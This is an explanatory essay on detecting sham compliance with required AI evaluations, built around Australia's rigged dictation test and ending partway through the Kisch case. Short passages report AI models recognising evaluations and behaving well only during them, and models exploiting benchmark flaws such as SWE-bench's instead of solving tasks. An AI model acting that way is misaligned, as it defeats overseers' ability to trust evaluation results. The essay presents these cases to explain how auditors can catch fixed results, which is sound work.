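# Sham Compliance with Required AI Evaluations: How a Result Fixed in Advance Can Be Detected

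## What it means for a required test to have a fixed result

A required evaluation is a test or assessment that someone must carry out, under a law or other binding rule, before or during an activity. For example, a car needs an emissions inspection to stay on the road, and since August 2025 the European Union has required providers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to evaluate those models for large-scale risks.

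A rule that requires a test protects people only if the result depends on what is being tested. A fixed result would have been the same whatever the qualities of the person or thing tested. For example, Australian officials used a dictation test between 1901 and 1958 to keep out immigrants they had already decided to refuse. Sham compliance means carrying out a required evaluation according to the required procedure when someone has already fixed its result. An inspector who signs a certificate without looking at the car has not complied at all, and missing readings may reveal this. In sham compliance, the test does take place, and every record of it can be accurate.

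Even an accurate test score changes nothing if the decision was predetermined, meaning that someone committed to it before the assessment that was supposed to inform it. A test score can also serve as a pretext, which is a stated reason for a decision that hides the real one.

### What an AI evaluation is

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, defines an evaluation as a set of tasks presented to a model. Capability evaluations measure how well a model performs tasks such as answering graduate-level science questions. Propensity evaluations measure how likely it is to behave in a certain way. Red-team testing probes a system for weaknesses as an attacker would. "Safety evaluation" is a looser term for any of these when they are used to assess whether the model could do harm. An audit is broader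 than an evaluation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the word for a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, and *Audit Cards* (2025) treats the evaluation as the part of a model audit in which someone runs the tests.

Under *Article 55* of the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them using standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, and must conduct and document adversarial testing. The article sets no pass mark. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers start on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties themselves. *Recital 114*, an explanatory passage in the European Commission's edition of the law, calls for evaluation in particular before a model first goes on the market, and accepts internal testing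 as well as independent external testing. A company may therefore test its own product. The result is partly a number and partly the company's conclusion about what the number means, and either can be fixed in advance.

Here, "pass" means the result that lets the developer proceed, whatever the score. On a test for a dangerous capability, such as helping someone build a bioweapon, a developer who wants to pass wants a low score. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) relays the researcher Righetti's observation that a model that cannot do the task is probably safe in that respect, but a model that can do it is not necessarily dangerous, since answering biology questions is a long way from equipping a novice to build a weapon. Low scores are also easy to get, because evaluators can miss capabilities if they do not adjust prompts and settings to draw out a model's best performance,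 as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns.

### Who fixes a result, and which way

A required test can be fixed to fail, which keeps people or things out, or fixed to pass, which lets them in. Rigging is easier to detect when the test is fixed to fail, because someone who is turned away knows about it and has a reason to complain, perhaps in court. When the test is fixed to pass, neither the examiner nor the applicant has a reason to complain, and the people harmed as a result may never learn that there was a test.

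The examiner is the first person to suspect of fixing a result, because the examiner picks the questions and marks the answers. *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, by Pierce and Snyder, studied vehicle emissions inspections and found a sudden drop in the distribution of readings at the legal limit. When the state tightened the limit, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately. Some owners may have paid for repairs, but it is hard to believe that so many engines became cleaner as soon as the limit changed. In many places the inspector is a private garage paid by the vehicle's owner, so the legal examiner is also a paid third party. A hired auditor has the same conflict of interest, because the client who wants the pass also decides who gets next year's work.

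The party under test can also fix the result by tampering with what the test measures. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez‐Richet and Skreta, 2022) derives the best test for an approver whose applicants can covertly falsify their true state at a cost. The test sets the passing standard above the real one, so even compliant applicants falsify to meet it. It also gives non-compliant applicants some chance of approval, because an applicant who might pass without falsifying has less to gain from doing it.

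Sometimes the applicant needs only to know the test in advance. *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) discusses a 1998 result by Foster and Vohra about calibration, the check that it rained on roughly 30% of the days for which a forecaster gave a 30% chance of rain. A forecaster who knows nothing whatever about the weather can choose forecasts strategically and pass, however the weather turns out. (The paper goes on to construct a test that resists this, under its own definition of manipulation.)

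### When a result carries information

Write P(pass | safe) for the chance that a safe system passes, and P(pass | unsafe) for the chance that an unsafe one does. A result is informative only if these two numbers differ. Bayes' rule gives the reason:

odds of "unsafe" after a pass = odds before × P(pass | unsafe) ÷ P(pass | safe)

If the two chances are equal, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay where they were.

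Suppose that 10% of systems are unsafe, and that an honest test catches 80% of those while wrongly failing 5% of the safe ones. Compare it with a test that everything passes, using 1,000 systems:

| | Honest test | Test that everything passes |
|---|---|---|
| Safe systems that pass | 855 of 900 | 900 of 900 |
| Unsafe systems that pass | 20 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| P(pass \| unsafe) ÷ P(pass \| safe) | 0.21 | 1 |
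| Chance that a system which passed is unsafe | 2.3% | 10% |

The honest test passes a fifth of the unsafe systems, but a system that passes it has about a 2.3% chance of being unsafe (20 out of 875), down from 10% before the test. A system that passes the other test still has a 10% chance. Failing the honest test raises the chance to 64%, while failing a test that every system fails leaves it at 10%.

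Corruption is often partial. If the examiner tests half the applicants honestly and passes the other half regardless, a pass lowers the chance only to 6.4%. This average can also mislead, because an examiner may treat most applicants fairly and fix the result for a chosen few. For those few the ratio is 1, even though the test as a whole looks respectable.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same ratio to attacks on AI models. Suppose a procedure draws harmful output from 90% of high-risk models and 10% of acceptable ones. If one attempt draws none, the odds that the model is high-risk fall by a factor of nine. If the procedure instead succeeds against 90% of both kinds, a failed attempt leaves those odds unchanged, even though the advertised success rate is still 90%. Rescoring or reformatting the results later cannot add information that the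 procedure never collected.

The calculation also goes wrong when the tested party is an AI model that can tell it is being tested. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) describes a naïve safety argument in which the odds that a model is malicious start out even, and a malicious model would misbehave independently on 1% of tasks. After a thousand clean tests, the odds of malice are below 1 in 20,000. But if a malicious model can recognise the tests and behave during them, it passes every time, and a thousand clean results leave the odds even. According to AAP's summary, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the report found that some models can already distinguish evaluation from deployment and change their behaviour accordingly.

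One can reach a similar conclusion without assigning any probabilities. Mayo (2018) argues in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* that data support a claim only if the method had some real capability of finding the claim false. She calls it "bad evidence, no test" when the method had "little or no capability" of doing so. Her wording includes methods that are "practically guaranteed" to agree with the claim. A sensible definition of a fixed result would also include near-guarantees, because an examiner who decides the results in advance has still fixed the test even if one applicant in a thousand gets a different result.

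### What a fixed result is easily mistaken for

A test may simply be too easy or too hard. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators not to compare models using such benchmarks, and to watch for "saturated" ones, on which all the leading models score too well to be told apart. For the models tested, the ratio may be close to 1, as it is with a fixed result. But a bad enough model would still fail the easy test, and harder questions would repair the test.

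Whether a test is too easy depends on what it is meant to detect. Kaur considers a benchmark of 520 prompts. A model that produces harmful output once in 100 tries has about a 0.5% chance of completing it without a single harmful answer. For a model that does so once in 1,000 tries, the chance is 59%. A result with no harmful answers is therefore strong evidence against the higher rate but very weak evidence against the lower one, even if nobody cheated. Someone who knows this can deliberately choose a weak test to fix the result, and examining the test alone will not reveal whether that happened.

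An honest test can also be flawed. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a research post by Hamin and Edelman for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes models that exploit flaws in a test instead of solving the task. One such flaw, in the coding benchmark SWE-bench, involved the version history of the code. NIST, the standards agency that houses the center, points out that outsiders could work out how far the loophole had affected the rankings because the benchmark's maintainers host the logs of past submissions. The maintainers' willingness to be checked is a fair sign that the flaw was an honest mistake, though it doesn't prove it.

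The line is not always sharp. Mayo describes clinical trials at Duke University from 2007 to 2010 that used a model meant to predict which chemotherapy would suit each patient. A student had warned that the developers removed more than half of the samples and validated the model only on those that fitted it best. When Baggerly and Coombes, at another cancer center, kept the training data and the test data apart, the predictions did no better than chance. Whatever the developers believed about their work, the validation was almost certain to come out well.

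Finally, a high pass rate is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the result was fixed, because nearly all the systems may deserve to pass. Suppose 1% of systems are unsafe, and a test catches 80% of those and wrongly fails 1% of the safe ones. About 98% of all systems pass, yet the test is still informative, since a system that passes has only about a 0.2% chance of being unsafe, down from 1% before the test.

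### Why a procedural audit can approve both tests

A procedural audit checks whether people followed and recorded the required steps, including whether qualified staff ran the approved protocol on the right system and kept complete logs. Both tests in the table could pass such an audit. Auditors can't estimate P(pass | safe) or P(pass | unsafe) from the audited records, because they don't show which systems were unsafe.

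*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) makes a related distinction between audits of the governance structures around an AI system and technical audits of the system's own properties. Procedural evidence can be useful. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) cites a review in which METR, an independent evaluator, examined OpenAI's method for testing whether its gpt-oss-120b model could be retrained for dangerous purposes. METR could recommend changes to the method without access to the model's weights. But an auditor who reads only the written procedures learns how the company meant the test to work, while working records may also show how staff bypass a control under pressure.

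An outcome audit checks whether the results agree with independent evidence about what was tested. One way to do this is a back-check, in which someone with no stake in the first result measures the same thing again. An accurate back-check of 100 systems that passed should find about two unsafe ones if the test was honest and about ten if its result was fixed in advance.

An auditor can find out faster whether a result is fixed by planting cases whose true answer the auditor knows and the evaluator does not. If the auditor plants three unsafe systems, the honest test, which passes an unsafe system 20% of the time, would pass all three less than 1% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008), while the fixed test would always pass them. Kaur asks AI laboratories for something close to this, a "positive control", in which they measure how often their procedure detects a dangerous capability in a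 reference model known to have it. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models, but almost none report the detection rate, and without it nobody can tell how much evidence of safety a clean result provides.

Sometimes the pattern of results is enough to raise suspicion, as with the emissions readings that Pierce and Snyder found bunched on the passing side of the limit. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency's algorithm, recommends that regulators judge high-risk AI systems on meaningful outcomes in the setting where they are used, rather than relying solely on predefined audit procedures. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance for AI companies. At the higher levels, auditors verify more claims directly instead of taking them on trust, aiming to rule out deception as well as error.

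All of this depends on independent evidence, which can be scarce where it matters most. For a harm that appears once in 10,000 tries, Kaur calculates that keeping the chance of a falsely clean result below 5% takes 29,956 prompts, more than 14 times the size of the largest suite in the study. Planted cases fail if the evaluator can recognise them and grade only those honestly. Even a successful outcome audit shows only that the results do not follow the facts. Corrupt and incompetent examiners can produce the same numbers, and telling them apart takes other evidence, such as the instructions the examiner received.

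## How Australia's dictation test was made impossible to pass

Between 1901 and 1958, Australian immigration officers could use a dictation test to keep almost anyone out of the country. The officer chose a European language and dictated about fifty words in it. Anyone who failed to write them down became a "prohibited immigrant", liable to prison and deportation. From the middle of 1903, officers made sure to choose a language the person could not write.

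The separate Australian colonies had earlier tests that were harsh and unfair, but some people passed them. Making the test impossible to pass required almost no change in the law.

### Why the law did not mention race

Before the six colonies federated in 1901, each controlled its own immigration. Most restricted Chinese immigrants openly, with poll taxes and limits on how many Chinese passengers a ship could carry for its size. In March 1896 the colonial premiers met in Sydney and agreed to extend these laws to "all coloured races". Several colonies passed such acts, but their governors sent them to London for approval, which the British government refused.

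*Avoid Stigmatising Them by Name* (Williams, 2020) explains that the British government was worried about India and Japan. Indians were British subjects, and in theory all subjects of the Empire were equal. Britain also wanted Japan's friendship, and the Japanese government resented any law that put Japanese people in the same class as other Asians.

When the premiers came to London in the summer of 1897 for Queen Victoria's Diamond Jubilee, Joseph Chamberlain, the Colonial Secretary, recommended that they follow the example of Natal, a colony in what is now South Africa. Natal had an act that did not mention race but barred anyone who could not write out and sign an application form in a European language. Hansard (1901), the official record of parliamentary debates, includes Chamberlain's request for "a form of words which will avoid hurting the feelings" of the Queen's subjects while protecting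 the colonies from the immigrants they objected to.

George Reid, the premier of New South Wales, told him, "We cannot veil the issue in that way." Reid also expected the test to let people through, because they could learn just enough English to fill in the form. But Chamberlain held the power of approval. In November 1897 he telegraphed the governor of South Australia that London would not approve the colony's racial bill, but that the governor could assent at once to one modelled on Natal's.

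Education was therefore a pretext from the start, and everyone in the room knew it. But the pretext alone did not fix the result, because an Indian merchant who could write English could pass Natal's test, whatever its drafters wanted.

Western Australia adopted a version of the test in 1897, New South Wales and Tasmania in 1898, and New Zealand in 1899, with a right of appeal to a magistrate. Victoria's parliament rejected the idea. One member complained that the novelist Émile Zola would fail the test. The bill's sponsor asked whether anyone would ever test Zola, and the member replied that this was exactly his objection, since the bill left too much to the officer's whim.

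By early 1899, officers at the port of Sydney had used the test to turn away at least eight Austrians and three Syrians, while four Italians and many more Austrians had passed. Williams counts the colonial tests as real because some people passed and others failed, though only in a weak sense. No colony clearly defined a pass, so whether an Austrian passed may have depended partly on the officer.

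### What the officer could choose

The new federal government's immigration bill at first required a test in English. According to Founding Docs, an archived website on Australia's constitutional documents, critics argued that an English test could discourage European migrants and help Japanese ones. The final wording in section 3(a) required fifty words "in a European language directed by the officer". Marginal notes in the Parliament of Australia's *Immigration Restriction Act 1901* (1901) cite the Natal, Western Australian and New South Wales acts, but the federal test gave the officer much more power than their tests did.

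| | What the person had to write | Who chose the language | How someone could prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natal, New South Wales, Tasmania | An application form printed in the act | Apparently the applicant | Learn the form by heart |
| Western Australia | Fifty words by a British author | The act (English) | Learn English |
| Commonwealth of Australia, 1901 | Any fifty words | The officer | No reliable way |

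Senator Richard O'Connor, who presented the bill to the Senate on 13 November 1901, explained that the officer would choose whom to test, the language and the passage. He said the free choice of passage was an improvement, because with a printed form a person with no knowledge of a language could memorise enough to pass.

He was right about that weakness, and examiners keep their questions secret for the same reason. But secrecy also gives the examiner discretion, and the clause did not specify how difficult the passage could be or how well the person had to know the language. O'Connor answered "He may" when another senator remarked that the officer could make the provision prohibitive.

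O'Connor said openly that he meant to exclude labourers, artisans and tradesmen of "alien coloured races". Officers would not turn away Europeans for being unable to read. He thought highly educated Indians and Japanese would be able to pass, and that Australia had no wish to shut them out. So the government had settled the result for Asian labourers before the act existed, while O'Connor expected educated travellers to get a genuine test. Senator Edward Pulsford, who opposed the bill, pointed out that an officer could fail a well-educated Japanese man by dictating a sentence in "some obscure language of Europe".

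### Who called it "chicanery"

In the best-known attack on the test, later in the same debate, a speaker argued that it would keep hardly anyone out if officers gave it honestly, because schools in Japan and India were teaching English to millions. If officers gave it dishonestly, the speaker said, the government would be involving itself, Parliament and hundreds of minor officials in "a gross and wilful piece of chicanery".

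Williams and *The Dictation Test*, an essay on a website about Chinese-Australian history, both attribute the remark to Senator McGregor. They rely on a summary in the next day's *West Australian* newspaper, which shortened the phrase to "gross chicanery". Hansard rules McGregor out, because the speaker refers several times to an amendment by "Senator McGregor". The senator who spoke next began by saying how glad he was to hear Senator Harney's position. The Biographical Dictionary of the Australian Senate, in *Harney, Edward Augustine St Aubyn (1865–1929)*, also credits Harney and gives the page in Hansard. The newspaper may have confused McGregor, who proposed the amendment, with Harney, who was defending it.

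Harney opposed Asian immigration and wanted the law to exclude people explicitly by race. McGregor's amendment would have done this, leaving no test to rig. According to the Gisborne Times' *Black Labor* (1901), a short telegraphed report, the Senate defeated the amendment on 6 December by a single vote.

The senators also argued over whether the colonial tests had worked. O'Connor reported that New South Wales had admitted only 51 men, twelve women and three children from overseas in two years and eight months. Senator George Pearce replied that 496 Asians had arrived in Western Australia in eight months, and that at most 109 of them could have come in under a separate scheme for contract labourers. Some of the others were returning residents, and Pearce admitted that he could not tell whether the rest had passed the test or been let in by a lax officer. Western Australia was also closer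 to Asia and enjoying a boom. Pearce's main complaint was that everything depended on how officials administered the law. Later events proved him right about that, though he had worried that officials would be too lenient.

### How a hard test became an absolute bar

Edmund Barton, the first prime minister, had promised the House of Representatives a test that would be "drastically effective", but at first some people still passed. Williams argues that this changed during the eighteen months after the act became law in December 1901, and that from June 1903 the test was an "absolute bar", apart from a handful of accidental passes up to 1909. He found the phrase "absolute bar" only in confidential instructions to officers, such as a set from 1911. According to the publisher's summary of Williams's later book, *Australia's Dictation Test* (2021), nobody passed after officials received more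 careful training.

Parliament did not have to amend section 3(a) to bring this about. An officer who dictated English to an Indian clerk in 1902 and one who dictated Estonian to him in 1904 would both have been following the same wording. The reason the clerk could pass the first test but not the second was in the officers' instructions, which the public could not read, and not in the act.

In the settled procedure, the officer first decided whom to test. The act allowed officers to test any immigrant, but they chose mostly people who were not white. New South Wales had once instructed customs officers, by regulation, to test only coloured people. Pulsford complained that the regulation went beyond the act, and the colony withdrew it. He told the Senate that the withdrawal was "only in name" because the officers knew very well whom to test.

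The officer then needed a passage, which the department in Melbourne supplied ready-made. The National Archives of Australia holds some of the English passages from 1925. Each was valid for half a month, so nobody could usefully pass a text on to the next ship. The passage for late September was about the build of the tiger, and the one for late October was about the life of the eel. Somebody who wrote English well could have managed any of them, so to fail such a person the officer needed to use another language.

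A person who failed had committed an offence punishable by up to six months in prison, and the government could also deport them. A ship's captain and owners risked a fine of £100 for each prohibited immigrant they brought, unless the immigrant was European. That gave shipping companies a strong reason to refuse passengers at the port of departure, so the test must have kept out many people who never sat it.

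Parliament amended the act several times, and each amendment left the officer's power intact or enlarged it. In 1901 the Japanese consul asked why officers could not test a Japanese immigrant in Japanese if they could test others in Turkish or Polish. In an apparent concession, Parliament replaced "a European language" with "any prescribed language" in 1905. The old rule was to stay in force until the government prescribed a language, and it never did. The National Archives of Australia's *The Immigration Restriction Act 1901* wrongly states that officers could choose any language after 1905. A departmental circular of 1927 confirms that they were still using European languages under the old rule.

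The 1905 amendment also changed "fifty words" to "not less than fifty words", because the government had lost a case in which an officer had not dictated exactly fifty. At first, officers could test an immigrant only during the first year of residence. The 1932 amendment gave them five years and let them repeat the test as often as they liked, so a settled resident could fail an entry test years after arriving.

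### Permission came before the test

The government exempted some people from the test, which Parliament had called an education test, because an official had already decided to let them in. It issued exemption certificates to non-European residents who were going abroad for a time and to non-European visitors coming temporarily to work, study or see family. A Chinese shopkeeper who went home to visit his parents needed a certificate to get back into Sydney, no matter how long he had lived there or how well he wrote English.

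Honest testing regimes also grant exemptions, so the certificates alone do not prove that the test was a sham. But they do show that officials made the real decision outside the test. Anyone the government wanted to admit received a certificate or was never tested. Hansard (1902) records that in April 1902 a minister told the Senate about some visitors whom officials had described as "cultivated gentlemen" on a short stay. The prime minister had considered their circumstances and decided not to apply the act to them, without needing to know whether they could take dictation.

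A 1914 letter, now in the National Archives of Australia, shows the same order of events for someone the government did not want. Gul Mahomed, who lived in Karachi, then in British India, had written to say that he wished to come to Australia and was ready to pass the dictation test. Atlee Hunt, the head of the Department of External Affairs, refused him before he had taken any test, replying on 3 August that "no authority can be granted for your admission". Hunt added that an officer could give the test in any European language, not necessarily one that Mahomed knew, so his offer to take it was useless.

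*A quiz to help you understand historical skepticism*, from the same history website, says that an officer who asked someone to sit the test had already decided to bar that person, and that the test was "merely the legal means" of doing so. It warns readers against thinking of the test as merely difficult or unfair. The documents support this account for the years after 1903. It fits the first two years less well, when some people still passed.

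### The circular of 4 March 1927

The clearest account of the method is a circular from F. J. Quinlan, Assistant Secretary of the Home and Territories Department, to the Collector of Customs at Fremantle in Western Australia. The National Archives of Australia has published the full text.

Under clause (a), headed "Test, when applied, to be effective", the test should serve as "an absolute bar" to a person's entry, or as a means of taking away the right to remain from someone who has already landed. Officers should "therefore" use a language that the immigrant does not know well enough to write from dictation. Quinlan openly states the result first, then derives the choice of test from it.

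Clause (b) states that the government had not yet prescribed any languages, that European languages remained lawful, and that officers should ordinarily use the department's own passages. It also covers the case of an immigrant who says he cannot write the chosen language but then starts writing it well. The government's lawyers had advised that the officer could not stop before the fiftieth word and begin again in another language, and that he had to finish any test he had begun. Quinlan's solution was for officers to take "every possible precaution" beforehand, in doubtful cases, to find out whether the person was likely to be able to write in that language.

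So the officer in effect gave two tests. The first was informal and honest. He tried to find out which languages the immigrant could write, and he had every reason to get it right. He then used what he had learned to make sure that the immigrant failed the second, official test. Good examiners also adjust questions to a candidate's ability, but they do it to measure that ability better. The officer gave more accomplished linguists more obscure languages so that they would fail too. In the notation of the previous section, P(pass) was close to zero for everyone the officer selected, educated or not, so a failure carried no information about anyone's education.

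Clause (c) sets out how officers should give the test. They had to take care because the department had lost "various Court cases" in which the other side showed that an officer had not applied the test correctly. Quinlan accepts that the immigrant may not know the language at all, but says the officer must still give him what would be a reasonable opportunity to write the passage "if he were literate and knew the language".

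As precautions, the officer should give the person pencil and paper and explain clearly what the person has to do, through an interpreter if necessary. He should read the whole passage once, then again slowly, a few words at a time, to the end, "whether the person attempts to write or not". If he has good reason to think that the person can write English, he may choose another European language. If no officer can read that language correctly, he may give someone else written authority to dictate the passage.

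An honest examiner would do most of these things too. An auditor checking the procedure could truthfully tick off the pencil, the paper, the explanation, the two readings and the written authority. An officer might even have to bring in an interpreter to explain to the immigrant, in the immigrant's own language, that he or she must now write in a different one. The government's defeats in court had made the procedure more correct without making the test any easier to pass.

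Clause (a), which the immigrant never saw, reveals the practice because it instructed officers to pick an unfamiliar language. Without that clause, an officer who picked one could say that he had made an unlucky choice.

### Yeung Cheuk's test in Estonian

*The Dictation Test* describes one of the last tests, which Yeung Cheuk sat in 1956. He had entered Australia at Sydney and worked for about a year as a cook in Chinatown before the authorities found him. The 1932 amendment allowed them to test him even that long after his arrival. An immigration officer gave him a passage in Estonian.

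The passage survives, and a modern translation shows how odd the choice was. The speaker has often heard people say that "they" live like monkeys, eat rice and spread human waste on their fields, but disagrees: "They are people, too, and want to live." The travellers then make slow progress towards a town. Nothing indicates whether the person who chose the passage had read it or just needed fifty words of Estonian.

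Yeung wrote nothing, and the officer recorded that he had "made no attempt". The record is accurate, since Yeung did fail to write fifty words in a European language that the officer had chosen, but it is worthless as evidence about him. The sheet would almost certainly have been blank too if he had been a professor of Chinese literature, fluent in English and French, or unable to write his own name. Knowing Estonian would probably not have helped, because the 1927 circular instructed officers to find out first whether a person knew the language and, if so, to choose another.

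He spent a short time in gaol at Botany Bay before he was forced to return to Hong Kong. Parliament abolished the test two years later and replaced it with a system of entry permits, under which an official could refuse someone without giving a dictation test. During the debate, the Labor member Jim Cairns warned that abolition should not hide that there was still "a restriction based purely on colour".

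## What the returns, the courts and the press revealed about the dictation test

The department kept its instructions confidential, so outsiders had to judge the dictation test by its results. The government reported these to Parliament every year, people who failed could go to court, and newspapers covered the cases that interested their readers. By 1928 a newspaper was joking that it was no wonder nobody passed, but the test continued for another thirty years.

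### The figures laid before Parliament

Under section 17 of Australia's 1901 act, the minister had to lay a return before Parliament every year. It had to show how many people had been refused entry, on what grounds, and where they came from, as well as how many had passed the test and how many had entered without being asked to take it.

Documenting Democracy's *Immigration Restriction Act 1901 (Cth)* records that officers gave the test 805 times in 1902–03, and 46 people passed. They gave it 554 times in 1904–09, when six people passed, and nobody passed after 1909.

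The pass rate fell from 5.7% (46 of 805) to 1.1% (6 of 554) in 1904–09. At the earlier rate, 554 tests would have produced about 32 passes, and the chance of six or fewer would have been less than one in ten million, so either the test or the people taking it had changed.

Most of the fall in passes came early. The historian Jeremy Martens, whose research appears on the blog History Snapshot, counts 33 passes in 1902, which leaves 13 for 1903. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Miscellaneous*, a chapter of an official yearbook, records one pass in 1908, one in 1909 and none in any other year from 1906 to 1914. The other four passes of 1904–09 must therefore have come in 1904–05. This fits Williams, who dates the "absolute bar" from June 1903.

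The number of tests after 1909 is harder to establish because the yearbook combines refusals on all grounds, including disease and criminal convictions. There were 42 refusals in 1910, then 83, 187, 109 and 54 in the following four years. The historian Barry York, in *Annual Returns on immigration*, estimates that the test stopped about 2,000 people from landing in all, nearly half of them in the first five years. Subtracting the 1,307 failures up to 1909 leaves roughly 700. At a pass rate of 1.1%, 700 tests would have produced seven or eight passes, and the chance of none would have been about 1 in 2,000.

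These totals are approximate. York, in *Maltese 'prohibited immigrants'*, warns that the figures for 1906 and 1925 are missing from the official record and that every count should be read as "at least". (The yearbook does have totals for 1906, so somebody must have had that year's figures at the time.)

In September 1901, just before the federal test began, a senator wanted to know how many Asians had passed Western Australia's colonial test, which required fifty words of English. Fremantle's inspector of police, John McKenna, replied that 20 had passed and 16 had failed since the start of the year. He could not give earlier figures because nobody had kept a record until recently.

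| Test | Times given | Passes | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australia, Asians only, January to September 1901 | 36 | 20 | 56% |
| Federal test, 1902–03 | 805 | 46 | 5.7% |
| Federal test, 1904–09 | 554 | 6 | 1.1% |
| Federal test, after 1909 | roughly 700 | 0 | 0% |

### What else could lower a pass rate

A fixed test produces a pass rate near zero, but so does a very hard test given honestly. *Responsible government in the Dominions* reprints a passage that an officer apparently set for a Chinese immigrant in 1908. It describes how the first living things in the sea began as separate cells and later clumped together with "a secretion of mucilage". Many native English speakers would have made mistakes in it.

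The mix of people taking the test also changed. Under a 1904 arrangement, Australia gave free entry to merchants, students and similar visitors who did not plan to settle. They were among the people most likely to write good English, and they now had less reason to take the test. So the pass rate should have fallen somewhat after 1903 even if every officer had been honest.

Deterrence could also affect the pass rate. Officers gave about 400 tests a year in 1902–03 and about 90 a year in 1904–09. York thinks that by the end of the First World War the test had become an effective deterrent to Asian immigration. The pass rate among those who still come goes up if people who write badly stay at home because they expect to fail, and goes down if well-educated people stay at home because they have heard that nobody passes.

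The returns couldn't show whether the results were fixed, because they counted passes among everyone tested without recording who could write. Detecting a fixed result requires comparing how often literate and illiterate people pass. A column for the language of each test would also have helped a great deal. If the returns had listed hundreds of Chinese and Indian travellers who had all failed in languages they did not know, no minister could easily have called the test a check on their education.

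The Western Australian figures come closest to filling that missing column. McKenna thought the colonial act did not work, since many of those tested could pass, "especially the Indians". The sample is only 36 people, and Martens suspects that some officers were poorly trained or lenient. Still, if even a third of the Asians who arrived in 1901 could take down fifty words of English, poor schooling does not adequately explain a federal pass rate of about one in eighteen soon afterwards.

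The most revealing numbers concerned people who never took the test. Between 1906 and 1914, according to the yearbook, 937,234 people entered without passing it, two passed, and officers refused 806 on one ground or another. The yearbook explained that officers generally did not impose the test on "persons of European race", so anyone who read the official statistics could see that the education test was for people who weren't white. This proved that education was a pretext, but not that the result was fixed, because officers could have chosen people by race and then examined them fairly.

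### The last man to pass

The case of the last person to pass the test shows how officials understood a pass. Lorenco De Garra, a 29-year-old from Manila, had worked in the pearling industry of north-western Australia since 1903. Early in 1909 he went to the customs office in the small town of Cossack and asked to take the test so that he could stay permanently.

The officer, H. H. Trigwell, dictated a passage in English, and De Garra wrote it down correctly. According to Martens, Trigwell had instructions to fail him next with a second test in a language De Garra did not understand. But Trigwell knew no other language well enough to dictate in it, so he asked De Garra to paint a watercolour called "Advance Australia" and then passed him.

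The local police were delighted with the result. A constable gave De Garra a job on the police cutter and described him as "a splendid penman". Customs officials spent more than a year trying to find out what had gone wrong, and one of them said he was "mystified".

The correspondence about De Garra involves only one man, but it is better evidence of a fixed result than the pass rate is, because nobody in an honest system would need to investigate why a man who wrote well had passed a writing test. It also shows how much the system depended on the officer. Trigwell gave a genuine test for a few minutes because he was unable to carry out a rigged one.

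### What the courts examined

People who failed the test could challenge the prosecution that followed, and some won, as in the case decided on the exact number of words. Williams describes "legal quibbles", going back to the colonies, that did little more than force amendments. Lowe Kong Meng, a Melbourne businessman and British subject from Penang, had challenged Victoria's right to apply its restrictions on Chinese people to him. The colony eventually amended the law to cover "every person of the Chinese race".

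The High Court of Australia's *Potter v. Minahan* (1908) concerned James Minahan, who was born in Melbourne to a white mother and a Chinese father. His father took him to China in 1882, when he was five, and Minahan returned 26 years later. A customs officer told him he would read out a passage in English, then read it again slowly if Minahan said he could write it. Minahan said he could not, and the officer skipped the second reading and told him he was a prohibited immigrant.

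A magistrate threw out the charge against Minahan. The government appealed to the High Court and lost. The court held that Minahan had remained a member of the Australian community during all his years abroad, so he was coming home and was not an immigrant (Bagnall, 2018, *Potter v. Minahan*). Two of the five judges, Isaacs and Higgins, disagreed on this point.

But those two agreed with a third judge, Richard O'Connor, that the officer had not given the test properly. O'Connor had presented the bill to the Senate in 1901, when Edmund Barton, who now sat beside him on the bench, was prime minister. The judges knew the act well, but the question before them was whether the officer had dictated the passage in the way it required. Chief Justice Griffith called even that point "of comparatively little importance".

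The officer had tested Minahan in English, the language of the country he wanted to enter, and Minahan admitted that he couldn't write the passage. So the result was probably correct, but three judges rejected it because of how the officer had reached it.

The department learned from its defeat. *James Minahan's Homecoming* describes a National Archives of Australia file, held under the name of the case, that includes a customs circular from Port Adelaide dated 8 April 1909. The 1927 circular required a second reading, which addressed the mistake in Minahan's test.

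Later cases raised similar legal questions. In 1925 the High Court of Australia had to decide whether Lucy Wong Sau, who was Australian by birth and had failed the test after returning from abroad, was coming back to Australia as her home. The issues before the same court in *O'Keefe v. Calwell* (1949) included the minister's power to deport people and the five-year limit for giving the test. A person could win by showing that the officer had no right to test her, or had tested her too late or in the wrong way, but not by showing that she could never have passed.

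### Kisch and the Gaelic test

In November 1934 the government tried to keep out Egon Erwin Kisch, a Czechoslovak journalist and anti-fascist who spoke several languages. Like Émile Zola, the novelist in the Victorian debate, Kisch was a well-known writer, and nobody could seriously have doubted that he was literate.

The High Court of Australia's *The King against Wilson and Another; Ex parte Kisch* (1934) describes Kisch's dictation test. On 16 November, stewards carried Kisch, who had injured his leg, off his ship on a chair and put him down on the roadway at Circular Quay in Sydney. An officer told him he would have to write fifty words of Gaelic at the police station, and the police would charge him if he failed. A constable from the north of Scotland, who had hardly used the language since childhood, read out a passage in Scottish Gaelic. Kisch tried to write it, then gave up. A magistrate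 sentenced him to six months' hard labour.

Kisch appealed. His lawyer, A. B. Piddington, argued that Scottish Gaelic was not "an European language" within the meaning of the act, that the constable did not know it well enough to examine anyone, and that the officers had first told Kisch only that the test would be in "Gaelic". The grounds listed in the law report did not include the claim that the officers had chosen the language to make Kisch fail.

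The government's lawyer, New South Wales attorney-general H. E. Manning, told the court that Parliament had meant the test mainly to exclude Asians and preserve a "white" Australia. He argued that Parliament had "retained the right to apply an arbitrary test" by leaving "an European language" undefined.

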